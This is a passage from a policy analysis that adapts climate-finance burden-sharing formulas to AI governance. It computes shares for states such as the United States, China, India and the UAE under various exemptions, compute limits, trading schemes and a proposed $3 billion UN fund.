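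The ceiling is the part of the UN scale that would most change the AI shares. The General Assembly lowered it from 25% to 22% in 2000, when the US Congress was withholding dues. A 22% ceiling in the AI index would cut the American share by more than half and raise everyone else's by 44%. China would owe 21.1%, the European Union 16.1% and India 3.2%. Beynon and Wickstead tested a 20% ceiling for climate finance because they saw no prospect of the United States paying the 40% or more that their models assigned to it. Under a 20% ceiling in the AI index, China would owe 21.7%, more than the United States, which has seven times its compute.

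| | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI index, equal weights | 45.8% | 14.7% | 2.3% |
| AI index, equal weights, 22% ceiling | 22.0% | 21.1% | 3.2% |
| AI index, capacity only | 19.5% | 19.4% | 3.5% |
| UN regular budget, 2025–2027 | 22.0% | 20.0% | 1.1% |
| Climate finance, Beynon, market rates | 46.9% | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| Climate finance, Beynon, PPP | 37.2% | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| Climate finance, Beynon and Wickstead, 20% ceiling | 20.0% | 11.7% | 0.5% |

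Beynon's 46.9% for the United States is nearly the same as the AI index's 45.8%, but for different reasons. The United States produced 19.6% of the world's emissions since 1979, almost the same as China's 19.5%, and its high income per person accounts for the rest of its share in Beynon's index. In the AI index, compute accounts for nearly all of its share.

The World Resources Institute's *Which Countries Should Pay for International Climate Finance?* ranks countries in the same order using a third method. The institute's calculator combines total and per-person figures for both emissions and income. Under per-person figures alone, the United States and Iceland would pay the same amount, while totals alone would favour small rich countries over large poor ones. The United States ranks first in almost every scenario, and China is a distant second in the one the institute describes in detail.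 Low-income countries with low emissions owe nothing in any scenario.

Other climate finance studies have added a third measure. ODI included population, as a sign of ability to respond to climate change, and Oxfam included foreign aid, as a sign of willingness to pay. Both applied their formulas to developed countries, where an extra measure does limited harm. Giving population a third of the weight in the AI index would lower the American share to 32% and more than triple India's, to 7.4%, which would defeat the purpose of exempting poor people.

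According to Beynon, each of these earlier studies assigned the United States more than 40% of what the 23 obliged donors should pay. Its actual share of their climate finance averaged 12% from 2016 to 2018.

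## When poorer states owe nothing

Ethiopia's share of a common AI burden is about 0.0004%, which most tables would round to zero. The difference matters more in a treaty, because a state that owes even a small sum has to budget for it, transfer it and answer for arrears. Owing nothing spares a state these obligations, but other governments may then see no reason to consult it.

The averaging formula never produces an exact zero. The lognormal curve used to model each country's incomes has no upper limit, so it places some residents above the threshold however poor the country is. The table gives the base-case results, assuming that India hosts 1% of the world's AI compute and that Ethiopia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates host none.

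| | Share of the burden | Owed per $1 billion of common cost | Per resident above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 0.0004% | $4,300 | under 1 cent |
| Nigeria | 0.26% | $2.6 million | 4 cents |
| India | 2.25% | $22.5 million | 4 cents |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.27% | $2.7 million | 25 cents |
| United States | 45.8% | $457.5 million | $1.37 |

The Ethiopian figure is very uncertain. It rests on roughly 570,000 people whom the formula places above the threshold of $11,000 a year, and a Gini coefficient of 0.35 instead of 0.295 would nearly quadruple it. Nigeria has about 62 million people above the threshold, but its share is still small because most of them exceed it by modest amounts.

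### Rules that make a share exactly zero

Negotiators who want some states to owe nothing have to add a rule, or change the formula.

A threshold on national average income is the simplest rule. If states with an average below $11,000 owed nothing, Ethiopia, Nigeria and most other low-income countries would be exempt. Together they carry about 0.6% of the burden, so the American share would rise only from 45.8% to 46.0%. India, with an average of about $11,800, would still pay in full. Moving the line to $12,000 would exempt India as well and shift 2.8% of the burden to everyone else. A small revision to India's income statistics could therefore create or cancel a bill of $22.5 million per billion. The rule also exempts Nigeria's 62 million better-off residents because the national average is low. Baer and colleagues designed the climate index to avoid exempting better-off people in poor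 countries.

A cut-off would exempt every state whose share falls below some minimum, whereas the United Nations raises tiny shares to its minimum rate. A cut-off makes administrative sense, since collecting $43,000 a year from Ethiopia for a $10 billion fund might cost more than it brings in. But the size of a share depends on population as well as income. A cut-off of 0.1% would exempt Ethiopia along with Iceland and Brunei, which are among the richest countries in the world per person. One high enough to exempt Nigeria, at 0.26%, would come within a hundredth of a percentage point of exempting the Emirates. Even if a hundred small states with an average share of 0.01% to 0.02% were exempt, the others would take on only another 1% to 2% of the burden.

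A list of exempt states could follow the UN's category of least developed countries, which includes Ethiopia but not Nigeria or India. Exempting the whole category would shift at most about 0.3% of the burden, and no rich state would benefit. But lists go out of date. The climate convention's 1992 list of states that must provide finance still omits the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and South Korea. Baer and colleagues rejected such lists in favour of one formula for all countries, though they expected a transitional period because governments were attached to the existing lists and did not trust one another.

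The product formula would exempt Ethiopia and Nigeria, but also any rich state without AI compute. If states with 5% of world capacity hosted no AI chips, they would owe 2.5% of the burden under the average formula and nothing under the product formula. Nigeria would lose its exemption if one of its universities had a cluster equal to 1,000 H100 chips, or 0.005% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Its share would then be about 0.06%, or $600,000 of every $1 billion.

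| Rule | Ethiopia | Nigeria | India | Emirates | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 0.0004% | 0.26% | 2.3% | 0.27% | 45.8% |
| Average income below $11,000 | 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 0.27% | 46.0% |
| Average income below $12,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28% | 47.1% |
| Shares below 0.1% | 0 | 0.26% | 2.3% | 0.28% | 46.2% to 46.7% |
| Least developed countries | 0 | 0.26% | 2.3% | 0.27% | 45.9% |
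| Product formula, no compute | 0 | 0 | 2.2% | 0 | 44.3% |

Exempting the poorest states costs the others so little that it should not hold up an agreement. The list exempts them with the fewest side effects, provided that someone revises it regularly. The decision on whether India should pay has a larger effect on what the others owe.

### India

India is poor on average, but about 600 million of its people are above the threshold, more than the population of the European Union. They have an average of about $8,200 each to spare. The climate index treats such a country as both a payer and a recipient. Baer and colleagues' publishers explained that developing countries with a sizable consuming class would have small but growing obligations, even while they received more than they paid.

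India's share of the burden depends heavily on how unequal the country is, which is disputed. The base case uses a Gini coefficient of 0.36, which gives India 2.25% of the burden. A recent figure of 0.255 would lower that to 1.8%. Some estimates put the richest tenth of Indians' share of national income at 57% to 60%. If incomes follow a lognormal distribution, a figure of 58% would raise India's share of the burden to 3.8%.

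India's compute share is also uncertain, and Indian companies plan to build large data centers. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that Reliance's planned one-gigawatt site at Jamnagar would hold 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Google and the Indian company AdaniConneX plan a gigawatt-scale campus in Visakhapatnam, costing about $15 billion over five years, according to Business Today's *From Mumbai to Jamnagar, India's data centre map is rapidly expanding* (2026).

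These sites would add less to India's share than their size suggests, because the world's stock is growing fast. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that just over 60 large sites, some still under construction, had a capacity of 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 27% of the world's deployed compute. That implies a world stock of about 44 million in July 2026, of which the Jamnagar site would be 2.5%. If the stock reaches 52 million this year and then grows 2.5-fold to 130 million by the end of 2027, the site would be less than 1% of it, and India would need about six such sites to host 5%.

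Forecasts for later years differ widely.

- Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's place in AI, counts 5 gigawatts of announced large projects in India and expects the world to have about 370 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031. If India built all of it, it would host 1.4% of the total and owe about 2.4% of the burden.
- Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update*, from a property consultancy, counts more than 8 gigawatts of committed and planned capacity of every kind. If all of that were for AI, India would host 2.2% and owe about 2.8%. Only 322 megawatts are under construction.
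- KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) projects that India's share of the global data centre market will rise from 2% or 3% to about 5% by the 2030 financial year. Most data centres do not run AI, but a 5% share of AI compute would raise India's share of the burden to about 4.3%.

Income growth could matter more. The next table shows India's share of the burden for different average incomes and compute shares, holding other countries' incomes constant.

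| Average income in India | No compute | 1% of world compute | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,700 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| $11,800 (today) | 1.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| $15,000 | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| $20,000 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 7.4% |

A rise in average income from $11,800 to $15,000 would add as much to India's share as hosting another 2.4% of the world's compute.

Canada, a mid-sized rich state, is a useful comparison. NationStat's *GNI, PPP (constant 2021 international $)* puts its national income at $2.29 trillion for 2024 at 2021 prices, or about $2.7 trillion at today's prices. Subtracting the threshold for its roughly 41 million people leaves about 1.6% of world capacity. If Canada also hosts 1% of the world's compute, it owes about 1.3% of the burden. India already owes more, and would even with no AI chips. The two would have owed the same when India's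 average income was about $8,700. Canada would now have to host nearly 3% of the world's compute to owe as much as India.

The comparison reverses at market exchange rates, which reduce India's capacity to almost nothing. Canada would owe about 1.5%, and India would owe that much only if it hosted 3% of the world's compute. India would therefore gain more from market exchange rates than from most exemptions. But under those rates its share would depend almost entirely on its data centres, including those owned by Google and other foreign companies.

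One could reasonably argue that India should not pay more than Canada under any formula, since the average Canadian has more than five times the income of the average Indian. But the index charges people rather than countries. On a $1 billion cost, Canada would owe about 32 cents per resident and India about 1.5 cents. The objection is stronger for the 0.5 points of India's total that come from an assumed compute share.

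### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates have high incomes, few people and, until now, little AI compute. Their 0.27% share comes entirely from capacity. The construction of one campus outside Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI expected to be its main user, would change that share quickly.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, based on satellite images, company disclosures and chip availability, listed no working chips at the site in November 2026. It forecast that the first two buildings would open in December, bringing the site to about 253,000 H100-equivalents. It projected about 2 million by January 2028, earlier than the 2029 date in Epoch AI's older list of clusters. The Emirati embassy in Washington has announced that the first advanced chips have arrived, as quoted in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*.

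| | Emirati compute | Share of world compute | Share of the burden | Owed per resident, per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI compute | 0 | 0% | 0.27% | 25 cents |
| First buildings | 253,000 H100-equivalents | 0.5% | 0.5% | 47 cents |
| January 2028 | 2 million H100-equivalents | 1.6% | 1.0% | 95 cents |
| Full campus, 2031 | 5 gigawatts | 1.4% | 0.9% | 86 cents |

These shares are based on world totals of 52 million H100-equivalents for the first buildings, 130 million for January 2028, and Europe 2031's figure of 370 gigawatts for the full campus. On these figures, the Emirates' share would nearly quadruple in little more than a year, then level off because the rest of the world is building too. A resident of the Emirates would still owe less than the average American, who owes $1.34 per billion.

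The second phase is doubtful. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that the Emirati company G42 and its partner Oracle can buy about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so that is enough for the first buildings but well short of 2 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, unless the allowance grows or other companies bring their own chips.

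Any exemption based on the old division between developed and developing countries would cover the United Arab Emirates, which the climate convention classes as developing, whereas one based on average income would not. Exemptions should therefore depend on current data rather than on a historical label.

### Exempting compute that serves basic needs

The climate index exempts poor households' survival emissions. An AI index could similarly exempt compute used for health services, schools or translation for speakers of languages that few commercial products support.

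Exempting compute that serves basic needs would do nothing for the poorest states, such as Ethiopia and Nigeria, which have almost no AI compute to exempt. When an Ethiopian clinic uses a translation model, the chips running it are probably in another country, so the exemption would reduce that country's share. The exemption could lower India's share by at most half a percentage point, which is all that its assumed compute contributes. If half of that compute served basic needs, India would save $2.5 million per billion.

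Compute used for basic needs is also hard to measure. Climate researchers could estimate survival emissions from incomes, but nobody can infer how a chip is used from its location or its owner's revenue. The same model on the same machine may draft a lesson plan and an advertisement within a second. Cloud companies could classify requests, but they would be reporting on customers in many countries, and every government would want its own definition of schooling. Procurement records would make it easier to identify compute that health or education ministries buy for themselves, but that is probably a small part of the total.

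A flat allowance per person avoids the question of use. Under such a rule, each state could, for example, host 1 H100-equivalent per 1,000 residents before any of its compute counted. At the July 2026 stock, the United States has about 93 per 1,000 people, the European Union 5, China 3 and India 0.3, if the base-case shares hold. India's responsibility would fall to zero and its share of the burden to about 1.8%. China would gain more, with its share falling from 14.7% to about 13.4%, because the allowance would cover a third of its compute. The American share would rise to about 48%. These shares assume that the other countries with significant compute have about 500 million people between them. An exemption meant for poor people would thus mainly benefit a country with a world-leading AI industry, which is a serious argument against it.

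The climate index excuses carbon dioxide from a cooking stove, although it warms the planet, because the household has no alternative. A translation service, by contrast, probably adds nothing to the risk from frontier models. If so, it should not count in a rich country either, and the right correction is a better measure of responsibility.

### Relocation, voice and oversight

At the scale of a research fund, exemptions would give companies only a tiny incentive to move their data centres to exempt states. With a fund of $10 billion a year, the charge of $50 million for each percentage point of the world's compute would be about $114 a year per H100-equivalent, based on the world's stock in July 2026. The first buildings in Abu Dhabi cost about $30,000 per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's figures, so each year's charge would be less than 0.4% of the capital cost, even if the government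 passed all of it on to the company.

Other costs are much larger than the charge. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. A site of that size with the same chips as Abu Dhabi would save about $14 million a year by avoiding the charge, so it would need about 35 years to make up for one year's delay. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models the trade in computing services for 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12% to 20%, because all countries buy the same expensive hardware at world prices. Modest difficulties with regulation, financing and trust are enough to cancel that gap.

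AI companies are therefore unlikely to build in the poorest states to avoid the charge. India and the Emirates are more plausible choices because they already attract large projects, which is another reason not to exempt them. The incentive to build in exempt states would also grow with the fund. At $100 billion a year, the charge over five years would come to about 19% of the capital cost, similar to the gaps that Lokshin found. Negotiators could remove the incentive by exempting only the capacity half of a poor state's share. Ethiopia would then owe nothing today, but a large data centre built there would create an obligation, as it would anywhere else.

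Some governments may prefer to pay a symbolic amount. A state with a contribution on record can claim a say in how others spend the money, and poorer states have had little say in AI so far. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes international AI frameworks that gained momentum without most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. At the UN's minimum rate, Ethiopia would pay only $10,000 per billion, instead of $4,300.

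Whether payment buys influence depends on the voting rules. Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote whatever it pays, though a member that falls two years behind on its dues can lose that vote. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund weight votes largely by financial stake. If an AI fund weighted votes by the index, Ethiopia's $4,300 would buy almost no influence and the United States would have nearly half the votes. Poorer states would do better to accept the exemption and insist on equal votes than to pay for a negligible share of the votes.

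A state that owes no money may still have duties, as it could under the climate framework. In the framework's second edition, Baer and colleagues required developing countries to make half of the emission cuts that would cost them nothing or save them money, and rich countries to make all of theirs, before the index divided the remaining effort. They required less of developing countries because poorer countries face financial and institutional obstacles even to profitable cuts.

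For AI, the comparable tasks would be to register large data centres, record the import and re-export of chips, report serious incidents and admit inspectors. These should depend on what a state hosts rather than on its income. The Emirates already accept some such conditions from the United States. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Washington approved chip exports to G42 on condition that it meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The institute urges Washington to publish the requirements, which would also let other host states copy them.

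Okolo and Raji count Nigeria and Ethiopia among 13 African countries that had published AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. Four Nigerian AI bills passed their second reading in the House of Representatives in December 2024. One of them provides for risk assessment and penalties, but Okolo and Raji judge that it lacks the technical specifications regulators would need. Writing those specifications and training inspectors would cost Nigeria money that the index does not count, so an exempt state may need outside help to meet its duties. Keeping customs records is the most urgent task, because smugglers can route chips through a country even if it has no AI industry.

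## What the shares would mean for limits on compute

The rule by which Baer and colleagues turned their shares into limits on emissions could also limit the compute that each state may host:

allowance = projected compute − share of the burden × total cut

If states agreed to cut the world's compute by 40% and divided the cut according to the base-case shares, the United States would lose about 25% of its compute, China about 59%, and the European Union and India about 90% each. The formula is meant to put the largest burden on the largest contributors, yet the United States, which has the most compute, would lose the smallest percentage.

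### The fraction each state loses

Suppose that the world gives up a fraction c of its projected compute. A state with a share C of world capacity and a share R of world compute bears w × C + (1 − w) × R of that cut, where w is the weight on capacity. Dividing by the state's own compute gives the fraction it loses:

fraction lost = c × (1 − w + w × C/R)

The formula assumes that a state's share of projected compute equals its responsibility share. This is nearly true for AI, because chips from earlier years make up little of the total. The United States accounted for 78% of the chips added in early 2026. If its share of projected compute were also 78%, its loss would be 23% instead of 25%.

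For a 40% cut with equal weights:

United States: 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 19.5/72) = 0.4 × 0.635 = 25.4%

China: 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 19.4/10) = 0.4 × 1.47 = 58.8%

The ratio C/R determines the result. It is 0.27 for the United States, 1.9 for China and about 3.5 for both the European Union and India. The table shows the fraction of its compute that each would lose in a 40% cut.

| Weight on capacity | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
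|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 33% | 25% | 18% | 11% |
| China | 40% | 49% | 59% | 68% | 78% |
| European Union | 40% | 65% | 90% | 114% | 139% |
| India | 40% | 65% | 90% | 115% | 140% |
| Everyone else | 40% | 64% | 87% | 111% | 134% |

A state whose loss is above 100% has a negative allowance, so it would have to switch off all its AI chips and then pay for cuts in other countries. With equal weights and a 40% cut, this happens to any state whose share of capacity is more than four times its share of compute. If the world's stock is 44 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates, before its first large data centre opens, would owe a cut of about 48,000 that it does not have. Nigeria would owe nearly as many, unless the agreement exempted poorer states.

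A deeper cut of 50% would leave the European Union, India and the rest of the world (counted as one group) each with a negative allowance. At 68%, China would have no compute left, while the United States would keep 57% of its own.

### Why the rule suits carbon better

Athanasiou and colleagues applied the same rule to climate policy and calculated that the United States' fair share of the worldwide effort in 2025 would be between 92% and 195% of its projected emissions, depending on the settings. With their middle settings the figure was 141%, more than the United States could cut at home, because it had 29.7% of the index but only about 11% of projected world emissions.

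For AI the relation is reversed, and the United States has 72% of the compute but 46% of the index. Its index share is lower because it has only 19.5% of the capacity. Any weight on capacity therefore moves part of the cut from the United States to states with less compute. That is reasonable for a bill, since rich states can pay for something they did not cause, but a limit on compute can only be met by states that have chips to give up.

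Negative allowances were also less of a problem for carbon. Baer and colleagues expected Britain's allowance to fall below zero around 2021, and intended this result. Britain owed 1,368 million tonnes of carbon cuts over 15 years, and in one case they illustrated, it made 424 million at home and paid for the other 945 million abroad. China and other developing countries had many cheap reductions to sell. Under the AI rule, the United States would be the only large party with allowances to spare.

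The baseline is another difficulty, because the rule subtracts each cut from a projection. World compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap 40% below the projected path would delay growth by less than seven months. A government would also gain by exaggerating its plans. If China added 100,000 H100-equivalents to its projection, the total cut would rise, but China would bear only 14.7% of the increase and its allowance would grow by about 94,000. Baer and colleagues expected "plenty of gaming" over emission baselines, and thought that international scrutiny of published projections would at least expose it. Projections for AI are harder to scrutinise. The size of the Abu Dhabi campus in 2028, for example, depends largely on export licences that Washington has yet to grant.

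### Equal percentages and equal amounts per person

With no weight on capacity, the formula reduces to c, and every state loses the same 40%. Economists call this grandfathering, because past use sets future entitlement. This is an odd result for a rule based only on responsibility, since "the polluter pays" usually sounds like a demand on the largest polluter. It happens because AI compute is so recent that states' past and present shares are almost the same. For carbon, the same rule would demand larger cuts from historical emitters, because their share of past emissions is larger than their share of present ones.

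An equal percentage cut is easy to explain, but it would preserve the United States' existing advantage of 7.2 times as much compute as China. Under the index with equal weights, that advantage would grow to about 13 times. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He also argues that Washington must be prepared to use the threat of throttling to win a mutual agreement, giving up that threat in exchange for pacing. If he is right about China, neither version of the formula is likely to appeal to Beijing.

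An equal allowance for every person is the opposite extreme. A 40% cut would reduce a world stock of 44 million H100-equivalents to 26.4 million, or about 3.2 for every 1,000 people. The next table compares the three rules, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | Before the cut | Index, equal weights | Equal percentage | Equal per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.7 | 23.6 | 19.0 | 1.1 |
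| China | 4.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| European Union | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| India | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 4.7 |
| Everyone else | 5.3 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 14.7 |

If compute limits were set per person, the United States would lose 97% of its compute, while China could keep everything it has. No American government would sign such an agreement. India would be allowed to host more than ten times its present compute, and Ethiopia about 430,000 H100-equivalents, but neither could use its allowance soon because both would still need chips, electricity and engineers.

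Baer and colleagues rejected equal emissions per person for a related reason. They thought it left poor countries too little room to develop as total emissions shrank, and that these countries needed money and technology more than an equal entitlement. Most poor countries use far less compute than any equal allowance would give them, so lack of room is not a problem for AI. They would still need money and technology, though, and an unused allowance has value only if its owner can sell it.

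### Limiting only frontier training

One fix is to apply the limit only to frontier compute, so that European banks and Indian hospitals keep their data centres. If the United States has 88% of frontier training and China 12%, then under a 40% cut with equal weights the United States would lose 24% of its frontier compute and China would lose 52%.

Together, those two cuts would reduce the world's frontier compute by only 28%, rather than 40%. Other countries would bear about 31% of the burden because of their incomes, but they have no frontier compute to give up. The reduction would be larger only if they paid the two powers to cut further.

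Leaving the other countries out of the formula does not help. The United States and China have almost equal capacity, so each would have about half of the total, and China's share of the burden would be about 31%. A 40% cut in the two countries' combined frontier compute would then require China to give up 102% of its own and the United States 31%. China would have to stop frontier training altogether, while American companies could keep more than two-thirds of their frontier compute.

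A frontier limit also needs a way to separate training from other work on the same chips. In the LessWrong forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), ptd notes that compute-based plans for slowing AI have often asked for research compute to stay below 20%. If that ceiling were a fraction of each company's compute, it would have the same effect as an equal percentage cut, and the largest owner would keep its lead.

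### Separating restraint from payment

A more promising fix would use responsibility to decide which states limit their compute, and capacity to decide which states pay for inspectors, chip registers and help for poorer states.

Athanasiou and colleagues did something similar for the climate. In their simplest method, every country cuts its emissions by the same percentage below their projected level, about 55% in 2025 on the strictest path. The index then determines who pays. On their middle settings, the United States would have cut 4,000 million tonnes at home and financed cuts of another 6,400 million elsewhere, while China would have received support for cuts beyond its own fair share.

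Under a 40% cut in compute, every state would give up 40% of its chips. If capacity alone set the payments, the United States would cover 19.5% of the common costs and China 19.4%. China could reasonably complain that it was paying about as much as a country with seven times its compute. Setting the payments by the full index would answer that complaint, because the United States would cover 45.8% and China 14.7%.

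This arrangement avoids negative allowances and the perverse result for the country with the most compute, but it does not change the American lead. A government that sees the lead itself as the danger needs a different kind of limit, such as the same ceiling for both countries.

### Trading allowances

If allowances could be traded, states with too few could buy from others, but under the index the money would go to the United States. To get back to an equal 40% cut, the other states would have to buy allowances for about 4.6 million H100-equivalents from American holders, including 1.1 million for the European Union, 0.8 million for China and 0.2 million for India. At an invented price of $1,000 per H100-equivalent a year, India would pay the United States about $220 million a year. Washington also seems unlikely to sell China the right to run more chips while it restricts sales of the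 chips themselves.

With equal allowances per person, trade would send money the other way. At the same price, Ethiopia's allowance would be worth about $430 million a year, or $3 per resident. American companies would pay roughly $18 billion a year for enough allowances to reach the level they would have under an equal percentage cut. This is less than 2% of the world's yearly capital spending on AI, although the price could be far higher if allowances were scarce. Security would probably be a bigger obstacle than money, because the United States would depend on other governments for permission to use its own data centres.

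Two published permit schemes avoid dividing compute between states. In the World Economic Forum article, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, caps the compute for those runs in a given period and auctions permits. Independent evaluators then assign each developer a risk multiplier. For example, a careless developer with a multiplier of 1.5 would need three times as many permits for the same run as a careful developer with a multiplier of 0.5. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the cap.

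The multiplier is the scheme's best idea because it rewards safeguards, which a raw count of chips cannot do. But an auction gives permits to the highest bidders, and American companies have the most money to bid. The article also concedes that "compute is not harm" and that developers could split a training run into pieces to stay below the threshold.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026) also propose a cap-and-trade scheme in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, but their aims are to save energy and help smaller companies compete. They would cap the electrical power that large companies use each year to run models for customers. They would leave training uncapped because they think a limit would harm research. Anyone worried about dangerous new models would want to cap training instead.

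Their scheme gives companies free allowances to discourage them from moving abroad. A company's allowance is its output, measured in arithmetic operations, multiplied by a benchmark for power per operation and by an adjustment factor. A company more efficient than the benchmark has allowances left over to sell. They prefer this formula to grandfathering, which sets the allowance at a fixed fraction of past use.

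Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would perform fewer operations under the cap. In their model, if a company's error rate halves whenever its operations double, and an allowance costs as much as the operation itself, the company performs 29% fewer operations. They assume that a company receives a fixed number of allowances. But under the benchmark formula, a company that performs more operations receives more allowances, which removes much of its incentive to cut. The benchmark would also favour states with the newest chips, which usually do more work per watt. US export controls keep most of those chips out of China.

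### Whether the risk can be divided

All these rules treat compute somewhat like carbon, where a tonne cut in Texas does as much good as a tonne cut in Shandong. The risk from frontier AI may not add up in this way. If the danger comes from one model that crosses some capability level, reducing the world's total compute does not help much as long as somebody can still train that model.

After a 40% cut on index allowances, almost everybody could still complete large training runs. Bornstein and Bedi put the top speed of an H100 at about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a conservative figure, and assume that it reaches half of that in practice. Even at that speed, China's remaining 1.8 million H100-equivalents could complete nearly four training runs of 10²⁷ operations a year, and the 23.6 million left in the United States could complete about fifty. The European Union's 230,000 could complete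 four or five runs of 10²⁶ operations a year.

Defenders of a limit on total compute can answer that risks from separate runs accumulate. Suppose each run above some size has an independent 1% chance of going disastrously wrong. Fifty runs then carry a 39% chance of at least one disaster, and thirty carry a 26% chance, so a 40% cut in runs removes about a third of the risk. This reply fails if most of the risk comes from the year's most advanced run, which companies would be the last to give up.

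The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit the gigawatts of new data centres they build. It argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, depends heavily on adding enormous amounts of capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. After training, total compute also determines how many copies of a model can work at once.

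Limits on individual runs also have weaknesses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals that would regulate any training run above a set threshold, ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI counted over 30 models trained above the highest of these thresholds by June 2025. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and one pair of researchers in the review suggested revising the threshold as often as every couple of months. A limit on total compute has a similar problem, but gives developers no reason to split their runs.

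The two kinds of limit could work together, with a limit on each run for the most dangerous models and a looser one on total compute to slow the race. States would need to agree on shares only for the limit on total compute. The limit on individual runs would be the same for every state, so the index would matter there only for dividing the costs of enforcement.

### Who the proposals would bind

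Most recent proposals set a common compute threshold. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review add a second threshold, above which only an international laboratory may train models, and one bans all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit every developer above a compute threshold and could pause its work.

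*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training and dangerous research, and track AI chips to check compliance. The agreement aims to preserve access to current AI applications.

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) proposes binding duties only for models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations that also show exceptional capabilities. He compares these duties to the rules that governments agreed after 2008 for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. The duties would be identical for American, Chinese and European models, which he thinks makes them negotiable between rivals. Poorer states would get help with open models and shared regional compute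 in exchange for their support. Under this bargain, developers' duties would depend on what their models can do, and low income would qualify a state for help rather than require it to give up compute.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that domestic regulation could come first and expand into international coordination, and that slowing American companies would slow China as well. On enforcement, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

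Governments have moved towards common thresholds, though mostly for testing and reporting. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, South Korean rules, a Chinese standards framework and a draft bill in the US Congress all use a threshold near 10²⁶ operations. A US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before releasing it, and rejects mandatory licensing.

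In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both sides' official texts. The quoted passages contain no limit on compute.

President Trump took a harder line at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle AI, though he also said that its bad elements needed careful management. The Turkish state news agency translated the phrase as "globalist regulation" in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a version aimed at international rules in particular. A treaty that allocated compute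 would fall under either version.

Xi Jinping told Trump the same day that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions no ceiling on training or division of the effort. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment would bind both armed forces equally but not reduce either country's compute.

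Unilateral American export controls on advanced chips are still the main limit on compute between the two countries. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over the controls remained unresolved after the meeting.

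## What the shares would mean for safety funding and transfers

The index is better suited to dividing costs than to setting limits on compute. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target for a global fund to help developing countries use AI (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). With equal weights on capacity and responsibility, the United States would owe about $1.4 billion of that and China about $0.4 billion.

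Guterres said the $3 billion was less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue, which is true for any company with revenue above $300 billion. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so companies spend $3 billion in little more than a day.

### Dividing $3 billion

The table shows how many millions of dollars each state would owe with all the weight on responsibility, with equal weights, and with all the weight on capacity.

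| $ million | Responsibility only | Equal weights | Capacity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,160 | 1,373 | 585 |
| China | 300 | 441 | 582 |
| European Union | 150 | 336 | 522 |
| India | 30 | 68 | 105 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Nigeria | 0 | 8 | 16 |
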